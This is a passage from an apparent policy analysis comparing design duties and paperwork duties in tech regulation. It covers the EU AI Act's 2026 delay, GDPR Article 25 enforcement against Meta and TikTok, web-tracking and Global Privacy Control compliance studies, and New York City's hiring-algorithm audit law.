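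Harmonised standards give companies a more direct way to shape the law than the court rulings Edelman studied, because their experts can help write the text that confers the presumption of conformity. Companies know a lot about how their systems fail, so their involvement isn't necessarily bad, but it lets them favour requirements they can meet with paperwork.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

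The amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) officially attributes the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. As a result, the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would have put the rules' effective start at risk and could have raised costs significantly.

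The amendment also reduced paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. All small and medium-sized companies, not just the very smallest, may now use a simplified route to quality management. The Commission no longer has to impose a standard template for monitoring after sale and will publish a voluntary one instead. None of these changes removes a mechanism from a product. Whether they weaken protection depends on how much the longer documents would have achieved, which nobody has measured.

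The European Union removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and told the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The same law added a prohibition that comes much closer to regulating how deployed systems behave. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" technical safeguards. Systems intended for such material are banned outright. "Reasonable" is vague too, but here investigators can start with what the system produces instead of the provider's documentation.

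### Was the delay justified?

The case for waiting is strongest for duties that depend on a measurement. In August 2026 a provider would have had to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy with no harmonised standard to define it, so authorities in different countries could have judged the same product differently. Every biometric provider would have needed a notified body while countries were still setting up the system for designating these bodies. Companies might well have bought template documents to protect themselves, and those templates could have come to be accepted as compliance.

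That argument is weaker for logging and human oversight. A provider doesn't need a European standard to record what its software did or to let a user override it. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time and postponed the ones that needed benchmarks. They could also have relied on Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable period, but those specifications were late as well.

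The delay also hurts the people these systems assess. An applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 won't have the protection they would have had under the original date. The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because companies whose experts help write the standards may benefit when the standards are late.

For some products, the effect will last longer than 16 months. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. In 2029, a private employer could still buy applicant-ranking software that has no log if the provider first sold that version in 2027. Most software changes too often for this to last indefinitely. But the exemption gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

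On balance, the delay was defensible for the accuracy and data quality requirements but much harder to justify for the simpler controls.

### No record of deployed behaviour yet

No provider has yet had to follow the high-risk rules, so there is no record of how deployed systems behave under them. The EU's account of early preparation describes a heavy cost burden on companies but doesn't report whether any of them changed a product.

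One process duty, in Article 4, started early. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. The 2026 amendment weakened this to a duty to take measures that "support" such understanding, and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level. To justify the change, the recitals cite the burden on smaller companies and the variety of organisations covered, but no evidence on whether the original duty had made staff better at using AI.

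The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to hiring, credit, policing and the other Annex III uses that now need only internal control. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces harm, and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work. It will have no results from actual use until providers have assessed products under internal control and people have used them for a while.

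## What GDPR enforcement decisions show about design duties

The AI Act's high-risk rules have no enforcement record yet, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one going back to May 2018. Article 25 requires organisations to design data protection into their systems, and other articles require them to write impact assessments and keep records. National data protection authorities enforce all these duties, and their published decisions often describe how a product worked and what the regulator thought was wrong with it.

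### Article 25, clause by clause

The duty binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The first paragraph covers data protection by design:

1. The controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risks to people. What counts as adequate can therefore differ between companies and change over time.
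2. It must act both when it decides how the processing will work and while the processing is going on.
3. It must adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures". The only example is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or something similar.
4. The measures must put the GDPR's principles into practice "in an effective manner". One of these principles is data minimisation, or collecting no more data than the purpose requires.

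The second paragraph, on default settings, is more concrete. Unless the user changes the settings, the controller may process only the data it needs for each purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. A default setting may not open someone's data to "an indefinite number of natural persons". Anyone can check this by creating an account and looking at it as a stranger would.

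Article 25(3) of the GDPR lets a company use an approved certificate as part of its proof of compliance. That is weaker than the AI Act's presumption of conformity for companies that follow harmonised standards.

Most of Article 25 requires a result without setting a numerical threshold, much like the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It doesn't name a mechanism that every product must contain. Its rule on default visibility comes closest to a test with a yes-or-no answer.

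The duty also does not bind some of the companies that make the design decisions. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023) points out that the GDPR only encourages software makers to follow Article 25 and leaves the responsibility with the controller. An employer that buys applicant-ranking software may therefore be responsible for a design it had no part in.

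### Impact assessments and records

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before a controller starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, analyse the risks and set out measures against them. Article 30 requires a register of what personal data the controller processes, why it processes them and who receives them. Article 33 requires the controller to record every data breach, and to notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

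A child's profile that is public by default breaches Article 25, however thoroughly the company has described it in an impact assessment. An assessment can still improve a product, and companies often use one to work out which measures Article 25 requires. The maximum fine for breaching either Article 25 or Article 35, which covers impact assessments, is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

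### Arguing a design case with documents

The phrase "technical and organisational measures" blurs the distinction between design and paperwork, because organisational measures include training, internal rules and audits. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, interprets "measures" as any method or means a controller uses. In its guidelines, the Board expects the controller to show that the measures work. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the controller can do this with metrics or by explaining its choices. A company can therefore answer a question about its product with a written explanation.

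Sometimes regulators treat a missing document as the design failure. In Hungary, an employee complained that someone had opened his email account while he was off sick. The authority found that his employer had no rules on using email accounts and equipment, held that this breached Article 25, and fined the employer about €2,860. When British officials audited 11 groups of schools, 72% had not documented or explained their measures for minimising and pseudonymising data. A school could have failed on this point even if it collected very little data.

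According to ComplexDiscovery's *A Fine Irish Day?*, the Irish regulator investigated 12 data breaches at Meta and found that the company lacked technical and organisational measures that would let it "readily demonstrate" the security it used in practice. The inquiry also covered the duty to keep data secure, but the violations the regulator found concerned accountability.

Other regulators have refused to accept documentation as an excuse for a failure. A Polish waste company disclosed a list of addresses where people were in quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic. It had assessed the risk of theft, trained its staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and installed alarms and encryption. The Polish authority said these measures were too general because they didn't address the risk that an authorised employee would leave a printed list on a desk or photograph it.

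In another Polish case, a probation officer lost an unencrypted USB stick with data on 400 people. The authority held that training staff was not enough and that the court employing the officer should have used encryption. A Finnish publisher had a channel for people who wanted to see or delete their data, but a technical error left some requests unanswered for seven months. The Finnish authority fined the publisher €85,000 and said such a channel must work at all times.

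These three decisions count against Edelman's prediction that regulators will come to accept policies as proof of compliance. However, each followed a leak, a loss or complaints from users, so the failure was already visible. They are weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a well-documented company before anything had gone wrong.

### The Future of Privacy Forum study

Michelakaki and Barros Vale wrote their study for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. They searched for public decisions and court rulings from before March 2023 in the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. More than 150 decisions by authorities mentioned Article 25. The study covers 92 cases: 82 decisions by authorities and 10 court rulings. The cases include an AI system that tried to recognise customers' emotions, live facial recognition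 at an entrance, and automated grading of students.

The study covers the cases judged most important because of the type of processing, the legal reasoning or the consequences. It is therefore a good guide to how regulators reason, but it can't show how often they reject a company's defence.

Regulators disagree about whether they can apply Article 25 before anything has gone wrong. Some are reluctant to find a breach of the article if an incident was isolated or if the company had not yet violated one of the GDPR's basic principles. Others have applied it before the planned processing started. The second, preventive approach fits the text better because the duty begins when the controller decides how the processing will work.

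The Irish regulator took that view in its 2022 decision on Instagram. Children could switch to a business account, which for a time required them to publish contact details, and new business accounts were public by default. Instagram's owner had restricted direct messages to minors and taken other steps against grooming. The regulator replied that these steps dealt with problems after they arose, while Article 25 is about preventing them. It also stressed that a risk is a possibility of harm, so it didn't need to show that an adult had used the details to hurt a child.

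Even a single authority can be inconsistent. The Belgian regulator decided five cases about unlawful use of personal data in election campaigns and found a breach of Article 25 in only one. It imposed fines under different provisions in the other four.

Michelakaki and Barros Vale also found that most authorities are reluctant to say which measure would have been good enough. In 2021 the Italian authority ruled that asking users their age and monitoring their behaviour wasn't enough to keep young children off TikTok. It ordered "suitable" barriers without explaining what those might be. When the same authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, it listed Article 25 among the provisions breached without further explanation.

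Security cases are often more specific. The Polish authority told the Warsaw University of Technology that it should have added a random value when encrypting stored passwords. The Finnish authority faulted a psychotherapy company for keeping its patient records on a server without a firewall. Security cases are probably more specific because specialists broadly agree on how to protect a password, but agree much less on how to verify a child's age without collecting still more personal data.

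When no method is established, a regulator has some reason not to name one, because doing so could make a poor technology the standard. But the company must then guess what to build, and its cheapest option may be to document its reasoning. Arguing that a control is too expensive rarely helps. Bologna's airport said that encrypting whistleblowers' data would cost too much, and the Italian authority still fined it €40,000.

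Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude that Article 25 is "capable of real bite", whereas critics considered it too vague to enforce. Their table of decisions by country lists 81 decisions with fines totalling about €772 million, most of it from a few cases. Ireland made only 4 of the decisions but imposed €670 million of the fines, or 87%. Finland and Poland made 12 decisions each, but their combined fines were about €3.2 million.

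The Irish total matches the sum of two fines on Meta, €405 million over Instagram and €265 million over data scraping. Only €75 million of the Instagram fine was for breaches of Article 25, so design failings account for about half of Ireland's €670 million, even counting the whole scraping fine. The study is convincing evidence that regulators can apply Article 25, but for most companies outside Ireland the financial threat looked much smaller than the headline fines suggest.

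### Three product designs

Meta's Facebook and Instagram had tools that let users find friends by phone number or email address. Scrapers, who use automated programs to collect data in bulk, could enter random phone numbers and learn which profiles they belonged to. In April 2021 the media reported that a dataset covering about 533 million Facebook users was available online. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* (2022) examined how the search and contact-import tools had worked between May 2018 and September 2019.

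Meta limited the rate of lookups and employed a team to detect and prevent scraping, and it argued that these safeguards were industry best practice. The regulator found them inadequate for a service of that size. Unusually, it suggested alternatives, such as detecting automated programs and returning a selection of near matches instead of the exact person.

The regulator fined Meta €265 million, all of it under Article 25, and ordered it to take specified remedial actions by a deadline. The order suggests the regulator still saw problems to fix in 2022, three years after the period it had examined. Its published summary doesn't list the actions or show whether Meta carried them out.

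Meta's token breach resulted from a flaw that was much harder to see. In July 2017 Facebook introduced a new video uploader. Facebook's existing "View As" feature let users see their own page as another person would see it. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) explains that a user of View As could open the uploader through a tool for birthday greetings. Facebook would then generate a token, a coded identifier that gave the user full access to that other person's profile. The user could repeat the process from that profile to reach more accounts.

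In September 2018 attackers automated this and gained access to about 29 million accounts, roughly 3 million of them in the EEA. Facebook's security staff noticed an abnormal rise in video uploads and removed the function shortly afterwards. Meta told Silicon Republic that it had acted as soon as it identified the problem.

The decision came in December 2024. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* (2024) lists a reprimand and four fines, without any order to change the product:

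| Failing | Article | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| The design didn't keep data secure against attack | 25(1) | €130 million |
| Tokens gave broader access than their purpose required | 25(2) | €110 million |
| The breach notification left out required information | 33(3) | €8 million |
| Meta didn't record the facts of the breach at the time | 33(5) | €3 million |

Design failings therefore accounted for €240 million of the €251 million, or nearly 96%. The comparison is unusually direct because one regulator judged both design and paperwork failings from a single incident. The ratio should not be generalised, however, because the design flaw exposed millions of people's data, while the paperwork failings came afterwards and exposed no one's.

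In its finding on defaults, the regulator applied the duty to a component inside the system that ordinary account holders could not inspect, rather than to a privacy setting. Users never chose how much access a token carried.

TikTok's defaults, by contrast, were visible to anyone. Computer Weekly (2023) reports that children's accounts were public by default, so anyone could watch their videos. Comments were also open to the public by default, as were "duet" and "stitch", which combine one user's video with another's. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023) covered the last five months of 2020. It ended in a reprimand, fines of €345 million and an order to make specified changes within three months.

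According to IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data*, €180 million of TikTok's €345 million fine was for unclear information rather than design. TikTok had told children that "everyone" could see an account without making clear whether that meant all registered users or anyone with access to the platform. The remaining €165 million covered all the other violations, including the design failings.

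TikTok had already changed some of what the regulator criticised. Matheson's *DPC fines TikTok 345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data*, a law firm's summary, reports that the regulator acknowledged steps TikTok had taken to comply. TikTok responded to the decision by pointing to many earlier improvements. The order still mattered because, after an objection from Berlin's regulator, the European Data Protection Board had added a finding that TikTok nudged children towards less private settings and extended the order to cover it.

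The case also shows how much regulators can disagree about what counts as "appropriate." The Irish regulator proposed to find that TikTok's age checks in late 2020 complied with Article 25. Italy's authority objected, having ruled against TikTok's age checks a few months after that period. The Board settled the dispute without directing Ireland to find a violation on this point.

### How late the decisions came

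| Case | End of the conduct examined | Decision | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta scraping | September 2019 | 25 November 2022 | 3 years 2 months |
| Meta tokens | 28 September 2018 | 12 December 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| TikTok defaults | 31 December 2020 | 1 September 2023 | 2 years 8 months |

The TikTok case was slow even though checking whether an account is public takes minutes. The Irish regulator sent its draft decision to other authorities only in September 2022, and resolving their objections took almost another year. Disputes between authorities can't explain the delay in the token case, because nobody objected to the drafts and nearly all of the six years had passed before they went out in September 2024.

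In the token case, the company's own security staff fixed the flaw long before the regulator ruled on it, so the decision did not cause the repair. The decision may still influence other designs, since a company that expects a nine-figure fine has a reason to check how much access its tokens give.

The reason for TikTok's changes is less clear. According to Matheson, regulators were already reviewing its treatment of children's data in January 2021, so changes made before the decision could still have been a response to regulators. Bad publicity or pressure from parents could also have prompted them.

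Regulators can act faster by issuing temporary orders. In January and February 2021, the Italian authority temporarily barred TikTok from processing the data of users whose age the company couldn't verify. The order applied to a product people were using at the time. A quick temporary order may do more to change how a deployed product behaves than a much larger fine several years later, although it gives the company less time to defend itself.

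### Fines for missing or weak impact assessments

Regulators also fine organisations that fail to assess risks. A Finnish company used GPS devices in its employees' vehicles to track their location without an impact assessment. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the authority fined it €16,000 and also found a breach of Article 25, because the company had not taken sufficient measures to make the tracking fair. The fine covers both the missing document and the poor design, so it doesn't show how much the company would have been fined for either alone.

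Facial recognition has led to more prominent cases. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of published fines, cites the Spanish airport operator Aena as an example of the legal risk of using facial recognition without an adequate impact assessment. It also reports substantial fines for larger associations and sports organisations that used biometric systems without an assessment or a sufficient legal basis.

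A regulator can easily prove that an assessment is missing by asking for it. Proving that an assessment is weak is harder, because the regulator has to argue which risks the organisation should have foreseen, and that involves much of the difficulty of a design case.

The effect on people depends on the remedy. If the company can pay the fine, write the document and carry on, only its files change. But Article 35 requires the assessment before processing starts, and regulators can suspend processing that breaks the rules. An airport could therefore have to switch off its face scanners until it had a valid assessment. A documentary duty enforced this way could change a deployed system more than the token decision did, since Facebook had removed the faulty function six years before that decision.

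### What the fine totals leave out

CMS recorded 3,062 fines up to 1 March 2026, totalling about €6.11 billion. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) gives a total of €7.1 billion up to January 2026. Amazon's €746 million fine, which DLA Piper counted, probably explains much of the difference. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court set that fine aside and sent the case back to the regulator. DLA Piper also warns that its French figures may be too high because they include some fines under other privacy laws.

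These totals can't show how much regulators enforce design duties. CMS sorts fines by broad causes, such as an insufficient legal basis or "insufficient technical and organisational measures to ensure information security". The second category can cover both a missing firewall and missing staff training. CMS doesn't give a separate figure for Article 25 in its summary.

The number of fines is also an unreliable guide to how much enforcement there is. Some authorities keep their fines confidential, and publication rules differ by country. Spain has the most published fines, but that may partly reflect its publication practice. Spot checks by CMS suggest that there are significantly more cases than its database shows. A few enormous fines raise the average recorded fine to €2.28 million, so the average is not typical.

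Even a complete list of fines would omit a company that quietly made its accounts private to avoid a penalty, as well as one whose unlawful product no regulator had examined. Complaints and data breaches prompt many investigations, so the list probably overrepresents failures that people notice. A company that collects too much data but never leaks it is less likely to appear. Fines could increase because companies are behaving worse or because regulators have hired more investigators.

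Fine records also usually end with the decision, so they don't show whether a company carried out an order or improved its next product. To find out, researchers have to examine the products, for example by measuring tracking on websites and in apps, or interview the privacy staff who worked on them.

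## Measurements of websites and apps under privacy law

Most tracking on websites and in apps starts with a message from the user's computer or phone, and anyone who controls that device can record the message. Researchers can therefore test a company's product without its permission, and they can repeat the test after a law takes effect, from another country, or with a privacy setting switched on.

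### How a crawler works

A crawler is a program that makes a browser visit a list of sites and logs what each page does. When a news page loads an advert or an invisible one-pixel image, the browser contacts another company's server. That company, known as a third party, can store a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser on other sites. Researchers match the logged addresses against public lists of known trackers and count how many trackers each site contacts. They can't tell from the log whether a third party deletes the data it receives or sells it.

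Consent banners cause a bigger problem. Under the GDPR and an older EU law on cookies, sites must ask before they track people, so many don't load trackers until the visitor clicks "accept". Most people accept, so a crawler that never clicks records less tracking than most visitors encounter.

Jha, Trevisan and colleagues measured this error in *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2022). Their crawler finds the accept button by comparing the text on a page with 258 phrases they collected by hand, the most common of which is "Ok". In April 2021 they ran it on 12,277 popular sites and compared each page before and after acceptance. The average number of trackers per site more than doubled after acceptance. On news sites it rose from 5.7 to 30.9, and to 47.7 when the crawler also opened a few inner pages.

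In a public archive of older crawls, the share of European sites with trackers drops abruptly in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Jha and colleagues call this drop an artefact, because the archive's crawler never accepts a banner. They are right about people who click "accept", but for people who ignore the banner, the drop is a real improvement, and one the law required. Compliance was still far from complete in 2021. About half of the sites popular in Europe contacted at least one tracker before a crawler clicked anything, although some of the cookies may only have tested whether the browser would store them.

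### Before and after the GDPR

For *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU After GDPR*, Hu and Sastry (2019) crawled the 100 most popular sites in the UK a week before GDPR took effect and again a week after. The number of third parties fell by more than 10% on average. Most of the drop came from sites that offered visitors a choice, where the average number of third-party cookies fell from 34 to 28. The average fell from 16 to 15 on sites with a notice but no choice and stayed at 13 on sites without a notice.

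Hu and Sastry also collected weekly browser records from nine people in the UK between January 2018 and January 2019. The number of third-party cookies per site dipped around May 2018 and then returned to about its earlier level. Timing probably helps explain why the crawl's results differ from these records, since the crawl ended a week after the law took effect, close to the low point in the records. Unclicked banners can't explain the difference, because the crawl accepted each site's default choices. Hu and Sastry suspect that people mostly accepted the default settings too, but nine people are too few to confirm this.

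*Clash of the Trackers* (Solomos, Ilia and colleagues, 2019) found a longer decline in tracking. It followed 5,100 popular sites through six crawls from September 2017 to April 2019. Until January 2018 the typical site contacted almost ten trackers, and by the last crawl it contacted about half as many. Google, Facebook and the other large trackers kept their share of sites. The crawler loaded only home pages, and the method description doesn't mention clicking on consent banners, so some of the missing trackers may load only after a visitor consents.

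Other studies found little change. According to Solomos and colleagues, Degeling and colleagues examined 500 leading sites in each EU country and concluded that the GDPR had not significantly altered the use of third-party cookies, and Sorensen and colleagues saw no significant general change across 1,200 popular European sites. In all these before-and-after studies, a shift in the advertising business during the same months would look like an effect of the law.

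### The same sites from ten countries

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) loaded the same globally popular sites from servers in ten countries in January 2025 and compared the 420 that worked in all ten. Sites made an average of 4.2 tracker connections when loaded from Germany, 5.3 from Spain, 11.2 from Australia and 11.7 from California. The average for the two EU countries was 50.5% lower than for the other eight.

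The crawler didn't interact with the banners, which makes the EU look better than it would for users who accept them. Yu and colleagues therefore accepted the banners by hand on 36 of the sites. In Germany, ignoring the banner led to 48.5% fewer connections than accepting it, compared with 21.1% fewer in California. If those 36 sites are typical, a German who accepts every banner would face about 8 connections per site and a Californian about 15, a smaller gap than when both ignore the banners.

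Yu and colleagues stress that they can show only a correlation between law and tracking, but the banners make a legal explanation more plausible. Of the 420 sites, 68 displayed a banner in Germany and Spain and nowhere else, which a company has to set up deliberately.

A law's wording does not ensure compliance by itself. South Korea also requires consent before tracking, yet 75.9% of popular Korean sites contacted a tracker and only 1.8% displayed a banner. Yu and colleagues rate enforcement in South Korea as less active than in Germany and Spain.

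### A signal that websites must obey

European sites design their own banners, and many nudge visitors towards accepting. California relies on a standard signal instead. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a business to stop selling their data, or sharing the data for advertising that follows them from site to site. It covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make half their revenue from selling such data. Residents can opt out on every site at once with a browser setting called the Global Privacy Control (GPC), which works like this:

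1. The user switches on the setting, which browsers such as Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo include.
2. The browser adds a short line to every request it sends and sets a value that scripts on the page can read.
3. A covered site must treat the signal as a valid opt-out. It can stop loading trackers, or pass the choice on to advertisers in a short code called a privacy string. In the older format, "1YYN" means that the user has opted out.
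4. An advertiser that receives the string must stop using the data for its own purposes.

Do Not Track, an earlier signal dating from 2009, was as technically simple as GPC, and most major browsers adopted it. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, note that a 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but not to obey it. The advertising industry largely ignored it. GPC has had legal force in California since January 2021, and Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon have since followed.

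### How many sites obey

Testing compliance is straightforward. The basic method, described in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023), is to visit each site once with the signal off and once with it on. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 11,708 sites this way in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. They counted a site as obeying if every privacy string it used changed to "opted out". Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested 7,896 sites in *One String to Rule Them All*. The table combines both studies' results with a figure for 2022 that Hausladen and colleagues quote from earlier work.

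| Date of crawl | Sites with a privacy string | Share that registered the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Smaller, differently chosen sample | 12% |
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |
| August 2025 | 1,310 | 47% |

Compliance appears to have risen steeply until the end of 2023 and then almost stopped rising. The samples differ, so small changes between the studies mean little. However, among sites using the newer string format, the share that set it correctly rose from 15% in April 2024 to 47% in August 2025.

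These shares leave out sites with no privacy string. Hausladen and colleagues found a string on only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data, so only about 15% of all such sites demonstrably obeyed the signal. The true share could be higher, because a site can also comply by not loading trackers, which this test would miss.

### Where the opt-out gets lost

A correct opt-out string has no effect unless it reaches advertisers. In Aziz and Wilson's first crawl, 82.7% of the advertisers never received a string in either standard format. In another crawl, Aziz and Wilson inserted a correct opt-out string into every page themselves instead of relying on the websites to set it. Half of the 20 largest advertisers they tracked still received it in fewer than 10% of requests.

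Tracking itself changed only modestly. Depending on how the crawler opted out, 57–64% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, but only 5–7% stopped loading them altogether. Some of the remaining traffic may be legal, because a site can keep sending data to a company whose contract forbids using the data for that company's own business. Outsiders can't see those contracts. Even so, an inspector who checked only for the string would pass many sites whose advertisers never learn what the user chose.

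Privacy policies are an even poorer guide to what a site does. In mid-2025, Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) examined 998 sites for *PrivAudit*, using a language model to read the policies and a crawler to count cookies. Of the policies on sites covered by the California law, 77% explained how to opt out, compared with 57% on other sites. Yet the median site in each group set three advertising cookies on a first visit. The covered sites are mostly larger and more commercial, so they might have tracked people even more without the law.

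Dawoud and colleagues also checked 151 covered sites whose policies promised to honour GPC. On 43 of them, switching on the signal didn't reduce advertising cookies at all. They report this as 39%, which excludes sites with no advertising cookies in one or both tests. Some of the excluded sites may have dropped their cookies because of the signal, so the 28% failure rate among all 151 seems fairer.

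A company's documents sometimes contradict each other. Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, collected the privacy policies of more than 2,000 large US banks. Of the banks with several policies, 55.2% said in the standard federal notice that they didn't share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy. Some banks ignored Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals even though they disclosed selling or sharing data.

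The company webXray has also reported that most popular sites keep tracking people who opt out, including sites with consent banners that Google had certified. According to *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, webXray sells its auditing tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, which gives it an interest in finding violations. However, the academic crawls had similar findings.

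### Fines and what followed

California's attorney general has reached three prominent settlements over opt-outs. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, paid $1.2 million in 2022 for failing to disclose third-party tracking and ignoring GPC. Healthline, a health information site, paid $1.55 million in 2025. Dawoud and colleagues report that it had shared health-related browsing data after people opted out, and that its banner falsely claimed to disable tracking. Disney paid $2.75 million for not properly honoring opt-outs, including those sent through GPC. The state's new privacy agency has also brought cases against PlayOn Sports, for not letting people opt out of tracking, and Ford, for making it needlessly difficult to opt out.

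These sums are tiny next to the largest GDPR fines, and there are very few cases. In April 2024 alone, Hausladen and colleagues found 1,946 sites that had a privacy string and didn't fully register the opt-out. Anyone with a browser can detect this kind of violation, but the chance of being penalized is small, so companies have little financial reason to comply.

It is hard to tell whether the settlements changed anyone's behaviour, because the crawls give totals for thousands of sites and don't show what Sephora, Healthline or Disney did afterwards. Compliance rose sharply between 2022 and the end of 2023, possibly because the Sephora case frightened other companies. But an amendment that took effect in January 2023 also gave sites a reason to obey automatic opt-out signals, by letting those that did so remove their "Do Not Sell" link. The change had a drawback too, since nearly a quarter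 of the sites that once had the link no longer offered any way to opt out, according to research on 25,000 leading sites that Hausladen and colleagues cite.

### Opting out on a phone

GPC has had much less effect in apps. In *From Ad Identifiers to Global Privacy Control*, Zimmeck, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 1,811 of the most popular free Android apps with and without the signal, on a phone that appeared to be in Los Angeles. The signal had no substantial effect on how the apps sold and shared data, although the law required at least 70% of them to obey it. Android has no GPC setting, so the researchers had to insert the signal into the phone's traffic. Many developers may never have written code to respond to it.

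The same experiment also tested a control built into the phone. Since 2013, Android users have been able to opt out of personalised advertising. When they do, the system withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Google forbids developers to use other identifiers for advertising instead. Opting out had no substantial effect on data sharing either, although withholding the identifier may make the data harder to link to one person.

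Apple goes further on the iPhone. Since iOS 14.5, an app must display a prompt and get permission before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, the phone withholds the advertising identifier. This takes effect at once in every app, without a complaint or an investigation. But Apple controls only what the phone gives out. A company can still try to recognise a phone from details such as its model, language and settings, a technique called fingerprinting, and do the matching on its own servers, where Apple can't monitor it. Zimmeck and colleagues note that Apple has had difficulty enforcing the prompts, and they cite research showing that iPhone apps often transmit data that their App Store privacy labels don't disclose.

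### Who does the enforcing

Dawoud and colleagues' cookie counts allow a direct comparison between asking a site to stop tracking and having the browser block it. The table shows how much each browser setting reduced advertising cookies on the sites that California's law covers.

| Browser setting | Reduction in all advertising cookies | Reduction in those set by third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track (a request without legal force) | 34% | 8% |
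| Global Privacy Control (a request with legal force) | 55% | 41% |
| Blocking third-party cookies | 28% | 1% |
| uBlock Origin (an extension that blocks known trackers) | 83% | 87% |

Legal force seems to make opt-out signals more effective. For third-party cookies, GPC did 33 percentage points better than Do Not Track on sites covered by the law, but only 11 points better on other sites. The two groups of sites differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

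uBlock Origin was far more effective than either signal because it stops the browser from contacting known trackers, whatever the site wants. GPC works only if the site, its consent software and its advertisers all cooperate, and most of them earn money from the data.

Browser blocking can still fail if it targets the wrong thing. The setting that blocks third-party cookies hardly affected the cookies that third parties set, because their scripts now store most of them under the visited site's own name. Critics of fixed rules predict this kind of narrow compliance, though here the rule that trackers get around is a browser feature. uBlock Origin avoids the problem for now because volunteers keep updating its list of trackers, which could not be done with a statute.

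Regulators could also make the few cases they bring affect more websites. Hausladen and colleagues advise them to focus on big publishers, which tend to use the same privacy strings on all their sites. In Dawoud and colleagues' sample, ten sources, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, accounted for 58.4% of the advertising cookies set by third-party scripts. An order against one of these companies could change thousands of sites at once.

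From 1 January 2027, a new California law will require any business that makes a browser to include an opt-out signal. Many more people will then be able to send one, but websites and advertisers will still have to act on it.

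## Audits of New York City's hiring algorithm law

Researchers can crawl a website without its owner's permission, but they can't test an employer's hiring software that way, because applicants see only an online form and, later, an invitation or a rejection. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, tried to solve this problem by requiring employers to hire an independent auditor to test their tools for bias and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

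The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks applicants. Mayuga, head of the city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, testified in *Oversight Hearing on the Impact of Automation* (2025) that it bans the use of such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must also post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

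Local Law 144 requires a test but sets no pass mark, so in the National Academies' scheme it is a narrow command about means rather than a performance standard. But it doesn't require any mechanism in the tool, so its effect on hiring depends on what people do with the test results.

### A worked impact ratio

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

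That figure is also the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group, although such a ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

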